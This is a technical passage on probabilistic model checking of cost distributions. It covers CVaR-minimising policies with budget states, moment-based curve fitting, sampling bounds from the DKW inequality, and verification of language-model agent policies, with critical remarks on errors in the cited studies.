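- In the **quantile** form, each atom has probability 1/m and the positions vary.

Both the categorical and quantile representations can distort a distribution. With categorical atoms at 0, 2.5, 5 and so on, a cost of exactly 1 falls between the first two, so the usual projection puts 60% of its probability at 0 and 40% at 2.5. The mean is still 1, but the variance rises from 0 to 1.5. With four quantile atoms, the cost of a single step on nails is represented by three atoms at 1 and one at 5, so the represented chance of a bad step is 25% instead of 20%.

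More atoms reduce these errors. When Elsayed-Aly and colleagues compared the results with the distribution from the forward algorithm, the differences approached zero for both forms as the number of atoms grew. The quantile form was slower. On a small model of a robot with a battery, it took 5 seconds with 100 atoms, while the categorical form took 0.63 seconds with 101.

### Adding the budget to the state

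To minimise CVaR, the program runs distributional value iteration on an enlarged model, in which each state is a pair (s, b) of an original state s and a remaining budget b. An action that uses r of the budget leads to a state with budget b − r. In each pair, the program picks the action with the smallest expected excess over b, instead of the smallest mean.

The right starting budget is the quantile of the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. The program therefore includes one initial state for every possible budget. Once the distributions have converged, it computes the CVaR for each initial state and returns the policy for the state with the lowest CVaR.

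A continuous budget would give infinitely many states, so the program allows only n evenly spaced values between a minimum and a maximum. The gap between neighbouring values is the stride, ς. After each step, the program rounds the remaining budget down to one of these values. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues give the exact rule in the extended version of their paper. With a minimum of 0, it is

$$b' = \varsigma \left\lfloor \frac{\max(0,\; b - r)}{\varsigma} \right\rfloor .$$

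The count of remaining budget can stop at 0 without affecting the result. Once the budget has run out, every further unit of cost adds one unit to the excess, so the least mean excess from then on is the least mean cost.

Bäuerle and Ott proved in 2011 that the method finds an optimal policy if the budget is continuous. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues add that the CVaR of the policy found with n budgets exceeds the optimum by an amount of order ς, so it approaches the optimum as n grows.

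The proof shows that a single rounding changes the value by less than ς/(1 − α), but the program rounds after every step, so the total error for a given stride can be larger. Suppose the stride is 10 and each step costs 1. After one step, a budget of 400 becomes 399, which the program rounds down to 390. After 40 steps the recorded budget is 0, although the robot has spent only 40 units. From then on, the policy minimises the mean and ignores the tail.

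When all costs are whole numbers, a stride of 1 avoids this because the remaining budget never needs rounding. But the running time grows with the number of budgets. On the small battery model, it rose from 7.8 to 78.6 seconds when the number of budgets increased from 11 to 101.

The method also assumes that the robot is certain to finish its task, since CVaR is infinite otherwise. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues conclude from this, and from each reward being bounded, that the total cost has an upper limit. That doesn't follow, because the delivery robot always finishes but may wait at its dock for any number of steps. In practice, the user chooses a maximum high enough that very few runs exceed it.

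### Checking the result

As on Herman's ring, the stopping threshold in step 5 doesn't guarantee an accurate result, and the error can be large. Suppose each attempt at a task costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.001, so the mean cost is 1,000. After k passes, the stored distribution describes runs that stop after at most k attempts, and the next pass raises its mean by 0.999ᵏ. With a threshold of 0.01 on this change, the program stops when the mean is about 990, which leaves an error of about 10, a thousand times the threshold.

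Ties cause a different problem, because the program for the lowest mean may switch between equally good policies from one pass to the next. The hospital robot's steady and risky routes both take ten minutes on average, so switching between them leaves the mean unchanged, but the distribution keeps jumping between a single value and two widely separated ones. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues note that their method for the mean is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy only if that policy is unique. The projection can also make a slightly worse action look better than the best one.

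For these reasons, they recheck every policy after the optimisation. They build its induced DTMC, which for a CVaR policy includes the remaining budget, and compute the distribution with the forward algorithm. The program can then replace the approximate mean and CVaR with much more accurate values. This check can't show whether a better policy exists, so it wouldn't reveal the loss from a coarse set of budgets.

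Simulation is an alternative when the induced DTMC is too large. Budde and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, which bounds the error in the whole cumulative distribution at once. With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, every estimated probability Pr(X ≤ x) is within about 0.014 of the true one. For two cells of nails, where no run has a cost above 10, this determines the CVaR to within about 0.2, which is enough to distinguish its value of 6.53 from the value of 6 for mud. Without an upper limit on the cost, no number of runs would be enough, because the simulation could miss a very rare run with an arbitrarily high cost.

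### Five benchmarks

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues tested the method on five MDPs:

- **Betting game.** A player starts with 5 units of money and can bet up to 5 in each of ten rounds. A bet wins its own amount with probability 0.7, wins ten times that amount with probability 0.05 and otherwise loses. The cost is 100 minus the final amount of money.
- **Deep-sea treasure.** A submarine looks for treasure for up to 15 steps. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.6. Each step costs 5, and the submarine also pays the difference between the most valuable treasure and the one it finds.
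- **Obstacle.** A robot crosses a 150 × 150 grid with scattered obstacles that delay it. One move in ten goes in the wrong direction. The cost is time.
- **UAV.** A drone surveys a road network with the help of a human operator. It has to visit three waypoints in any order, and the cost is again time.
- **Energy.** A robot on a 15 × 15 grid has to visit three places. Three moves in ten go astray. If its battery runs out, someone has to take it to the charging station, which causes a delay. The cost is the time for the whole mission.

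The betting game and the treasure hunt come from *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021), according to Elsayed-Aly and colleagues' web page for their models. The next table shows the results of distributional value iteration with 201 categorical atoms, using 51 budgets for Energy and 101 for the other models.

| Model | Minimises | States | Time | Mean cost | CVaR |
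|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | mean | 890 | under 1 s | 61.9 | 98.0 |
| | CVaR | 90,000 | 36 s | 85.3 | 92.2 |
| Deep-sea treasure | mean | 1,200 | under 1 s | 359.3 | 474.6 |
| | CVaR | 120,000 | 72 s | 370.1 | 458.6 |
| Obstacle | mean | 23,000 | 97 s | 402.7 | 479.2 |
| | CVaR | 2.3 million | 15,051 s | 402.9 | 478.4 |
| UAV | mean | 17,000 | 4 s | 123.8 | 168.8 |
| | CVaR | 1.7 million | 2,366 s | 134.9 | 169.1 |
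| Energy | mean | 26,000 | 108 s | 184.0 | 382.0 |
| | CVaR | 1.3 million | 9,384 s | 184.6 | 380.9 |

PRISM's ordinary value iteration, which computes only the mean, took ten seconds on Energy and less than a second on each of the others. Minimising CVaR took over four hours on Obstacle. Most of the extra time comes from the budgets, which multiply the number of states by 51 or 101. The CVaR method is still an advance, since one earlier method needed more than two hours for an MDP with about 3,000 states.

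Elsayed-Aly and colleagues don't state the level α for the results in the table, so it's hard to tell how severe the worst outcomes are. They give α as 0.7 only for the mud-and-nails robot. We can infer little more from the results than that α was above 0.5. In Energy, the worst 1 − α share of runs takes 382 time units on average and the mean over all runs is 184, so that share can't be more than 48%.

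The gain from minimising CVaR varies a lot and is easiest to interpret in the betting game, where a cost of 98 means ending with 2 units of money. Under the policy with the lowest mean cost, the player ends with 38.1 units on average, but only 2.0 in the worst share of runs. Under the policy with the lowest CVaR, the player ends with 7.8 units in the worst share and 14.7 overall. Both amounts are higher than the 5 units a player would keep by never betting, but the overall average is more than 60% lower than under the first policy. The trade-off is more attractive in the treasure hunt, where minimising CVaR lowers it by 16.0 and raises the mean by 10.8.

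In the UAV model, the policy that minimises CVaR has a CVaR of 169.1, 0.5 time units lower than the other policy's 169.6. The other policy's CVaR appears to be 168.8 until the forward check corrects it. The CVaR policy's missions take almost 11 time units longer on average, which few operators would accept for a 0.5-unit improvement in CVaR.

In Obstacle and Energy, CVaR differs by only 0.8 and 1.1. The forward check showed errors of about 2%, or more than 9 units, in both CVaR values for Obstacle, and between 1 and 2 units for Energy. The table therefore isn't accurate enough to show whether the CVaR policies gain anything on these two models, or how much.

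One possible explanation is that these models have little risk that a policy can avoid. Another is the rounding of the budget, with a stride of 6 in Obstacle and 10 in Energy. If a move takes one time unit, even the largest budget runs out after 100 moves in Obstacle and 50 in Energy, while missions take about 403 and 184 time units on average. For most of the mission, the program would then choose the actions that minimise the mean. The betting game avoids this problem if the whole cost is incurred at the end, when no decisions remain.

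This explanation fits the experiments in which Elsayed-Aly and colleagues varied the number of budgets on the treasure hunt and on smaller versions of Obstacle and Energy. More budgets generally led to policies with a lower CVaR. Running the full Energy model with a stride of 1 would settle the question for that model. It would require 501 budgets and, if the time grows in proportion to the number of budgets, about 26 hours.

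### The case for CVaR and the case against it

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues choose CVaR for its coherence, because measures without it may be unsuitable for rational decisions. One condition is the rule that the risk of a total can't exceed the sum of the separate risks. Two cells of nails, for example, have a CVaR of 6.53, less than twice 3.67. The other three conditions are:

- If one policy costs at least as much as another on every run, its risk is at least as high, which isn't always true with a variance penalty.
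- Adding a fixed cost of 10 to every run raises the risk by 10.
- Measuring costs in a different unit rescales the risk and changes nothing else.

Because CVaR is coherent, waste never improves it, but a policy that minimises CVaR can still be wasteful on good runs. Suppose a jammed lift delays the hospital robot on 30% of trips, which then take 60 minutes whatever the robot does. On the other 70%, it can take a direct route in 5 minutes or a detour in 50. The CVaR at level 0.7 is 60 minutes either way, while the mean is 21.5 minutes with the direct route and 53 with the detour. A program that minimises only CVaR may return either policy.

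Rigter and colleagues show that several policies can share the lowest CVaR, and that optimising CVaR alone may lead to poor average performance. They therefore choose the policy with the lowest mean cost among those with the lowest CVaR. On four test problems, this gave a lower mean cost than the best existing algorithm without worsening CVaR. The method of Elsayed-Aly and colleagues lacks this second step, so part of the large increase in mean cost for the betting game may be unnecessary.

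A more fundamental objection is that CVaR isn't consistent over time. *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, a study of how people and animals plan under risk, treats time consistency as desirable in a risk measure and presents time-consistent alternatives to the usual form of CVaR.

On the two cells of rough ground, the robot's best plan is to take nails again after a bad first step. But if it then recalculates for the remaining cell, it finds a CVaR of 3.67 for nails and 3 for mud, so it chooses mud. A robot that replans after each step therefore takes nails first and mud second, whatever happens. Its CVaR for the whole path is 6.67, which is worse than driving through mud all the way. To get the 5.87 that the program computed, the robot has to keep to its original plan and budget.

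One can restore consistency by applying CVaR at every step to the cost of that step plus the remaining risk. The robot then never has a reason to change its plan, but it also treats every cell as if it were the only one. On a path of ten cells it would choose mud, at a total cost of 30 in every run, although the worst 30% of runs over nails cost only about 24 on average.

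## A drone's energy use and a coupon collector

The forward algorithm and distributional value iteration both need whole-number rewards and a model small enough to go through state by state. Two studies from 2025 each handle a case where one of these requirements isn't met. One fits a curve to the energy use of a drone whose rewards are real numbers, and the other samples runs from a model with 17 billion states.

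*Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains*, by Xiaotong Ji and colleagues, models a drone's flight as a DTMC with five phases (take-off, stable flight, manoeuvring, descent and landing), in which each transition uses some energy. A flight uses 7.51 units on average, but few flights use close to that amount because the distribution has two humps. The mean lies to the right of the main one and far from the other.

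Ji and colleagues compute a few moments of the energy distribution and fit a smooth curve to them. This avoids counting energy in whole thousandths of a unit, which would require a program to track thousands of possible totals in every state.

### Computing the moments

The k-th moment of X is the mean of Xᵏ. The equation for the delivery robot's second moment came from squaring the remaining reward, split into the first step's reward and the rest. Raising the same sum to the k-th power with the binomial theorem, and writing uᵢ(s) for the i-th moment from state s, one gets

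$$u_k(s) = r(s)^k + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, r(s)^{k-i} \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, u_i(s').$$

All moments are 0 once the task is complete. Only the term with i = k contains unknowns, because the program has already computed the lower moments. Computing K moments therefore requires solving K linear systems, each with one unknown per state.

For the delivery robot's third moment, the two aisle states have 2³ = 8 and 12³ = 1,728, and the shelf has 0.9 · 8 + 0.1 · 1,728 = 180. At the dock,

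$$u_3 = 1 + 3 \cdot 4 + 3 \cdot 27 + 0.5\,u_3 + 0.5 \cdot 180,$$

where 4 and 27 are the average first and second moments after one step. The solution is 368.

The equation printed in the drone study sums from i = 0 to k − 1 instead of from 1 to k, so it omits the term containing the unknowns. For k = 1, it would make the mean twice the current state's own reward. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, since the reported mean agrees with PRISM's.

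In *Highly Incremental*, Schröer and Katoen (2026) obtain moments differently, by keeping a running total τ and replacing each reward a with (τ + a)ᵏ − τᵏ. These increments add up to Xᵏ, so a tool that computes only means can compute any moment. Replacing the k-th power with other functions gives the probability of passing a threshold or the expected excess over a budget. The running total would enlarge an explicit model, but they use a verifier that reasons about programs symbolically.

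### Fitting the curve

An Erlang distribution describes the sum of *a* independent waiting times, each exponentially distributed with the same rate λ. Its mean is a/λ and its standard deviation is √a/λ, so a larger *a* gives a narrower peak relative to the mean. A mixture of several Erlang distributions can have several peaks.

The method has four steps:

1. Compute the first K moments of X.
2. Fix the shapes a₁, …, aₙ of the n components. The main experiments use K = 3 and three components with shapes 3, 9 and 27.
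3. Let an optimiser choose the common rate λ and the weights ωᵢ so that the mixture's moments are close to those of X. The objective also rewards high entropy, which favours a curve that assumes as little as possible beyond the moments.
4. Read off the probability of staying within a limit r from

$$\Pr(X \le r) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i \Big(1 - \sum_{j=0}^{a_i-1} \frac{(\lambda r)^j e^{-\lambda r}}{j!}\Big).$$

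Choosing the shapes as well would give a much harder optimisation problem, with a mixture of whole and real numbers.

In the experiments, Ji and colleagues also shift the curve to start one standard deviation below the mean, at 2.60 for the drone. The curve gives every lower total a probability of 0. This causes little error if the distribution has a short left side and a long right tail, but with a bell-shaped distribution it would leave out the lowest 16% of runs.

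### A shortcut without a curve

Suppose the requirement is only that X stays within r with at least a given probability. The moments may then settle the question on their own. Cantelli's inequality bounds the share of runs that exceed the mean μ by a or more:

$$\Pr(X \ge \mu + a) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + a^2}.$$

To see why, take any b ≥ 0. The mean of (X − μ + b)² is σ² + b². On every run with X ≥ μ + a, this square is at least (a + b)², so the share of such runs is at most (σ² + b²)/(a + b)². Choosing b = σ²/a minimizes this bound and gives the formula.

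For the drone, Ji and colleagues consider the requirement that at least 65% of flights use no more than 15 units. A version of the inequality with third powers guarantees at least 68%, so the requirement holds without fitting a curve. The inequality is too weak to settle a requirement of 80%, but the fitted curve shows that this requirement also holds, and simulations confirm it.

The ordinary inequality gives a slightly tighter bound here. The drone's standard deviation is 4.91, so the share of flights above 15 is at most 24.1/(24.1 + 7.49²) = 0.30, and at least 70% stay within the limit.

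The third-power version also needs X − μ + b to be non-negative, since the cube of a negative number is negative. The paper omits this condition. Without it, the printed formula with a = 1 and b = 0 would give an upper bound of 0 on the chance of winning a fair bet that wins or loses 1. For non-negative rewards, b ≥ μ is enough to meet the condition.

### How close the curves come

Ji and colleagues compared their curves with the results of a million simulated runs per model. For the MDPs, they used the DTMC induced by PRISM's optimal policy. The table shows the largest gap between Ji and colleagues' cumulative distribution and the simulated one, and the same gap for a histogram built with the method of Elsayed-Aly and colleagues.

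| Model | States | Gap, histogram | Gap, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 396 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Betting game | 891 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Deep-sea treasure | 1,756 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Herman's ring | 2,048 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Leader election | 1,050 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Drone | 13 | – | 0.05 |
| Future investor | 2,899 | – | 0.17 |

The last two models have real-valued rewards, so there is no histogram to compare with.

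The fitted curve is closer on every other model except leader election, where the total is always a whole number from 2 to 10. A histogram with a bar for each value can reproduce this distribution exactly. A smooth curve can't jump, so it is off by at least p/2 at a value with probability p. At least one of the nine values has a probability of 1/9 or more, so the gap for any smooth curve is at least about 0.056.

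The gaps for the histograms are large because the bars are coarse. The forward algorithm avoids these gaps by computing every cumulative probability to within ε, and it is practical for a ring of this size.

An error of 0.09 or 0.14 is large for most requirements. If the true probability of meeting a deadline is 0.90, an error of up to 0.09 means the computed value could be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.99.

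Using more moments and components can help, but it doesn't always. On the future investor model, three moments and three components give a gap of 0.17. Four moments and six components reduce it to 0.07, but three moments and five components increase it to 0.26. A mixture of five components can reproduce any mixture of three by setting two weights to 0, but the optimiser may miss the best solution, and a better match of three moments doesn't guarantee a better curve. All these fits took less than five seconds on a laptop.

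### Is the error bounded?

Ji and colleagues say their approximation has a theoretically bounded error. The three theorems they offer in support are all about limits. The first rounds the rewards to an ever finer grid, the second splits each step into ever more random stages, and the third uses a mixture of infinitely many Erlang distributions that become ever narrower. None of them bounds the error for a particular number of moments and components. The algorithm takes an "error bound" ε as input, but uses it only to decide when the optimisation has stopped improving.

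The first theorem is also too strong as stated. It implies that, for any ε > 0, some grid approximates the whole cumulative distribution to within ε. Suppose a run's total reward is 1 or √2 with equal probability. No evenly spaced grid that starts at 0 contains both values, so at one of them the true distribution jumps by 1/2 but the approximation doesn't jump. On any such grid, the two therefore differ by at least 1/4 near that value.

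Very different distributions can have the same first three moments. Suppose a trip uses 100 units of energy on 99% of runs, 90 on 0.5% and 110 on 0.5%. The energy use has mean 100 and standard deviation 1, and its third moment matches that of a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. But 99.5% of trips use at most 100 units, compared with 50% under the normal distribution. Portnoy (2014), in *Exact Probability Bounds under Moment-matching Restrictions*, analyses how far a distribution can be from normal if it has the same first few moments. With four matching moments, the cumulative probabilities at the mean can still differ by as much as 1/3, and matching the fifth and sixth moments doesn't reduce this maximum.

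*Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)* (Lindsay and Basak, 2000) gives a general bound on how much two distributions with the same first few moments can differ at a point x. For the delivery robot, the bound allows distributions with the same first four moments to differ by up to 0.52 at the mean of 5 units, but only by 0.002 at 25 units. A few moments therefore can't provide a useful guarantee near the middle of the distribution.

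Even these bounds assume that the moments match, but in the drone study they may not match exactly, because the optimiser trades accuracy in the moments against entropy.

### Sampling a model with 17 billion states

Computing moments still requires one unknown per state. Statistical model checking, which the simulator modes use, avoids this because it samples runs and needs to store only the current state.

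Budde and colleagues demonstrate this on a version of the coupon collector's problem. A collector buys packs of four random coupons until they have all 15 kinds, and X is the number of packs. The model has 17 billion states, which at 16 bytes each would fill 272 gigabytes.

The size is partly due to the way the model is written. Only the number of kinds collected so far matters, so 16 states are enough, and there is even a formula:

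$$\Pr(X \le x) = \sum_{j=0}^{15} (-1)^j \binom{15}{j} \Big(1 - \frac{j}{15}\Big)^{4x}.$$

This makes the model a good test, because one can compare the sampled answers with exact ones.

The method rests on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart (DKW) inequality. Let F be the true cumulative distribution of X and F̂ the one observed in k independent runs, so that F̂(x) is the share of runs with a total of at most x. With probability at least 1 − δ,

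$$|\hat F(x) - F(x)| \le \Delta \ \text{ for all } x, \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

The true curve therefore lies in a band that extends Δ above and below the observed one. At 95% confidence, Δ is 0.136 for 100 runs and 0.043 for 1,000, so the full band is 0.27 wide in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Making the band ten times narrower takes 100 times as many runs.

### One band, several answers

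The band directly gives an interval for the true t-quantile, from the observed quantile at level t − Δ to the observed quantile at level t + Δ. For t = 0.3 and 100 runs, these levels are 0.164 and 0.436.

The same band gives an interval for CVaR, which modes computes for the lower tail. At level 0.3, CVaR is the mean of the 30% of runs with the fewest packs. The lower end of the interval is the mean obtained by assuming that a share Δ of runs had a total of 0 and filling the rest of the 30% with the lowest observed totals. The upper end is the mean of the next 30% of observed runs after the lowest share Δ is skipped.

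All these intervals are correct whenever the true curve lies in the band, so the 95% confidence holds for them jointly, however many statistics the user asks for.

Budde and colleagues report these results from modes. The embedded controller is a continuous-time model with 8,548 states.

| Model | Runs | Mean | 0.3-quantile | CVaR, lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon collector | 100 | 13.11, at least 10.08 | 10, in [9, 11] | 8.90, in [4.56, 10.14] |
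| | 1,000 | 12.90, at least 11.82 | 10, in [10, 11] | 8.71, in [7.28, 9.21] |
| Leader election | 100 | 1.17, at least 0.89 | 1, in [1, 1] | 1.00, in [0.55, 1.00] |
| Embedded controller | 100 | 0.35, no interval | 0.13, in [0.10, 0.20] | 0.35, no interval |
| | 1,000 | 0.33, no interval | 0.17, in [0.15, 0.19] | 0.33, no interval |

For the coupon collector, the exact values are 12.82 for the mean, 10 for the quantile and 8.58 for CVaR, so every interval is correct.

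The paper doesn't state the confidence level, but the leader election row fits 95%. The lowest 30% of observed runs all have a total of 1. If, at that level, a share of 0.136 of all runs could have had a total of 0 instead, the average of the lowest 30% would be (0.3 − 0.136)/0.3 = 0.55, which is the lower end of the reported interval.

The CVaR estimates for the embedded controller can't be right. CVaR here is the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes, so it can't be higher than the 0.3-quantile, but the table gives 0.35 for the CVaR and 0.13 for the quantile. The CVaR estimates equal the means in the same rows, so they may be means entered in the wrong column. Modes gave no interval for the mean or the CVaR because it couldn't establish that this model's rewards have a lower limit, which quantiles don't require.

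A confidence interval for a quantile may never shrink to a point, however large the sample. In an example by Budde and colleagues, X is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so its 0.5-quantile is 1. To rule out 2, a sample would have to show that Pr(X ≤ 1) is at least 0.5. This probability is exactly 0.5, and the lower edge of a valid confidence band is nearly always below 0.5, so the interval almost always includes 2.

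The coupon collector's 0.3-quantile is easier to estimate, because 33.8% of runs take at most 10 packs and 22.7% take at most 9. With 10,000 runs, the interval would almost certainly contain only the value 10. The delivery robot's 0.9-quantile is harder, because the robot completes 89.91% of trips with 12 units of charge, which is just below 90%. It would take about 2.4 million runs to rule out 12.

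### Why the mean has no upper limit

The band allows a share Δ of the probability to belong to runs with arbitrarily large totals, so it gives no upper limit on the mean. It does give a lower limit, because rewards are non-negative. To compute this limit, modes sets the highest share Δ of the observed totals to 0 and averages the result.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when a tool gives an upper limit anyway. In its example, one run in 1,000 earns a large reward and the rest earn nothing. A sample of 500 runs includes the large reward only 39% of the time. Without it, the textbook interval based on the normal distribution contains only 0. In the paper's experiment, the interval was correct only about 39% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

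If the reward has a known maximum, the missing share can be no higher than that, which also gives an upper limit. This limit may be loose. For example, if the collector always stopped after 100 packs, 1,000 runs would give an upper limit of about 17 for the mean. For models without a maximum, the 2024 paper derives an upper limit from the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest reward. But even for a model with five states, this method involves runs of more than 100 million steps, so it proves only that a limit is possible.

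CVaR avoids this problem only because it averages the lowest outcomes. If a cost has no maximum, sampling gives only a lower bound on its high-end CVaR, as it does for the mean, and a lower bound isn't enough to show that a robot is safe.

### Knowing when to stop

Sampling until the interval is narrow enough invalidates the guarantee, because whether the program stops depends on the sample. Budde and colleagues surveyed tools for the 2024 paper and found that only two of the ten that estimate a probability to a chosen precision used a valid method by default. PRISM's simulator was among the other eight.

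Budde and colleagues address this by sampling in stages. By the end of stage i, the user has done a total of n · i² runs, and the result of that stage may be wrong with probability δ/2ⁱ. These probabilities add up to δ, so the user can stop after any stage. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, Δ is 0.018 after the third stage, which brings the total to 9,000 runs. If the user had fixed that total in advance, Δ would be 0.014. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses the related problem for MDPs with intervals that stay valid however long sampling continues.

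An MDP raises a further difficulty, because a simulator needs a policy before it can produce a run. In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025), D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues pick policies at random. Each policy is a 32-bit number, and a hash of that number and the current state selects the action, so the simulator can follow a policy consistently without storing a table of its choices. This method finds good policies in models too large for Storm, but it can't show that a policy is optimal, because the sample may have missed a better one.

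### Fitting or sampling

For the models in the drone study, sampling gives a stronger guarantee than curve fitting and needs few simulations. By the DKW inequality, the distribution from the million simulations that Ji and colleagues used as a yardstick is within 0.0014 of the true distribution with 95% confidence. It would take 738 simulated flights to match the fitted curve's gap of 0.05 for the drone, 228 runs to match the gap of 0.09 on Herman's ring, and 64 to match the gap of 0.17 on the future investor model. The sampled results would also come with a known confidence level, whereas a fitted curve's accuracy is unknown until someone checks it against simulations.

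Moments are more useful for very rare outcomes. The delivery robot's fourth moment about the mean is 803, so at most 803/95⁴ of its trips, or about one in 100,000, can use 100 units or more. This bound is certain if the model is correct. Establishing the same limit by sampling, with 95% confidence and the best standard interval for a single probability, would take about 370,000 trips, all using less than 100 units.

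## Language-model agents and models learned from data

So far, someone has written each model down in full. When a neural network makes a robot's decisions, nobody can write its policy down by hand. The exact probabilities are also unknown in most real systems, so engineers estimate them from logs. A model checker still returns an answer to four decimal places, but that answer describes the model, so its accuracy for the real system depends on how accurate the policy and probabilities in the model are.

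### Querying a language model in every state

A large language model (LLM) generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, present a tool that checks an LLM's decisions in a world that an engineer has written as an MDP. Starting from the initial state, the tool does the following:

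1. It describes the current state in words and asks the LLM for an action.
2. It looks for the name of an action in the reply. If it finds none, it can fall back on a default action.
3. It adds the states to which the action can lead, and repeats steps 1 and 2 for each new one.
4. When no new states appear, it passes the resulting chain to Storm.

The induced DTMC contains only the states that the LLM's choices can reach. The method works for any LLM because the tool needs only the model's replies.

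The experiments covered five open models with up to about 7 billion parameters on three small tasks. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole, and slips sideways on two moves out of three. In the taxi task, the agent must not run out of fuel, and in the stock market task, it must not lose all its money and shares. The last row of the table is for a small neural network that learned each task by trial and error.

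| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

All three properties are probabilities. Each task also has a reward function, but the tool doesn't use it.

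On the lake, four of the LLMs do hardly better than an agent that picks directions at random, which falls in with probability 0.986. Mistral never falls in, but it also never gets near the frisbee. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, and the only policy that fits is to choose "up" everywhere along the top edge, so the agent slides back and forth there forever. A query for the expected number of steps to the frisbee would have revealed this failure, because the answer is infinite.

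The taxi results need similar care. The prompt mentions the fuel station but not passengers, so a taxi can pass the test without carrying anyone. DeepSeek's chain has six states, and the tool counted two faulty replies, so the zero may be partly due to the default action.

The chains are small, with at most 17 states on the lake and 691 in the stock market. The LLM's replies take up most of the time. DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed over four hours for the lake, or about 15 minutes per state. Larger worlds need other methods. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) groups states together and computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that a neural policy does something unsafe. Existing probabilistic model checkers proved ineffective on encodings of the same problems.

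The tool also gives the LLM only the current state and a fixed random seed, so the same prompt always produces the same reply. Most agents in use keep the conversation history and sample their replies at random. The five models are much weaker than current ones, so the scores don't measure how well an LLM can plan today.

Random replies are the easier of the two to handle. If the LLM chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the induced chain has the transition probabilities

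$$P(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s,a,s').$$

The software that ran the models didn't provide these probabilities. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) models the text itself as a chain, which requires access to them. Each state is a piece of text, and each transition adds a token. To keep the chain small, the method follows only the most likely tokens at each step, enough to reach a total probability of, say, 0.9, and sends the rest to a terminal state. Over ten tokens this can leave up to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the probability unexamined, and more if a limit on the number of tokens followed at each step is reached before the 0.9. The method is therefore much better suited to short outputs, such as the name of an action, than to long answers.

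### Steps, tokens and tool calls

Putting a cost query to the chain of an LLM policy would take little extra work. An engineer would add a reward of 1 to every state to count steps, or only to states where the agent calls a tool. With a fixed seed, the LLM's reply in each state always has the same length, so the number of tokens is a whole-number reward too. The query for the lake would be

```
R{"tokens"}=? [ F ("frisbee" | "water") ]
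```

The target includes the water so that the mean stays finite. The forward algorithm would then give the whole distribution, with its quantiles and CVaR, but Gross and colleagues have not tried this. A newer study, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), again uses the reward function only to train policies and notes that verification does not need it.

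Tokens are harder to count when the agent remembers earlier steps. Suppose an agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, each step adds 500 tokens, and each step finishes the task with probability 0.1. The agent takes ten steps on average, and in a run of exactly ten steps it reads 27,500 tokens. But the mean over all runs is 50,000 tokens, because the total grows with the square of the number of steps and long runs account for most of the mean. The model's state therefore has to include the step number.

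Some costs have formulas. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the expected number of calls when an agent checks its work and repeats whatever fails. If each call goes wrong with probability ε, and the agent checks after every k calls at a price of c calls, the expected cost of getting one batch right is

$$(k + c)(1-\varepsilon)^{-k}.$$

With ε = 0.02 and c = 5, completing a batch of 13 calls takes the equivalent of 23.4 calls on average, compared with about 80 if the agent checks after every call. A model checker could also compute quantiles, which the formula does not give. Each attempt takes the equivalent of 18 calls and succeeds with probability 0.77, so the 0.99-quantile is four attempts, or 72 calls.

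### Chains learned from an agent's behaviour

One can build a probabilistic model of an agent by watching it work and counting how often it moves from one situation to another, instead of writing the model by hand. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of LLM agents. Thirteen rely mainly on temporal logic and only one on a probabilistic model, which the survey calls a gap, given how randomly these agents behave.

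The count is somewhat too low because it omits AgentGuard, a tool from September 2025 that learns an MDP while the agent runs and checks it with Storm. The survey's main search missed the tool. A repeat search found it, and all three reviewers judged it relevant, but they followed their protocol and left it out.

Koohestani (2025) applies AgentGuard to an agent that repairs software with 14 tools. The developer defines the states, such as "collect information" or "try to fix the bug", and the tools are the actions. One reward query computes the minimum expected number of cycles until the agent finishes. Koohestani suggests that a very high value points to a loop and could trigger an automatic stop, but reports no measured values.

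The minimum expected number of cycles is a poor warning sign if the model leaves the choice of tool open, as an MDP does. Suppose the agent searches the code on 95% of cycles, which changes nothing, and writes a working fix on the other 5%. The agent then takes 20 cycles on average to write the fix. In the MDP, the minimum is 1, because the best policy writes the fix at once, and the maximum is infinite, because the worst policy searches forever. Computing the average of 20 requires keeping the observed frequencies of the agent's choices and checking the resulting DTMC.

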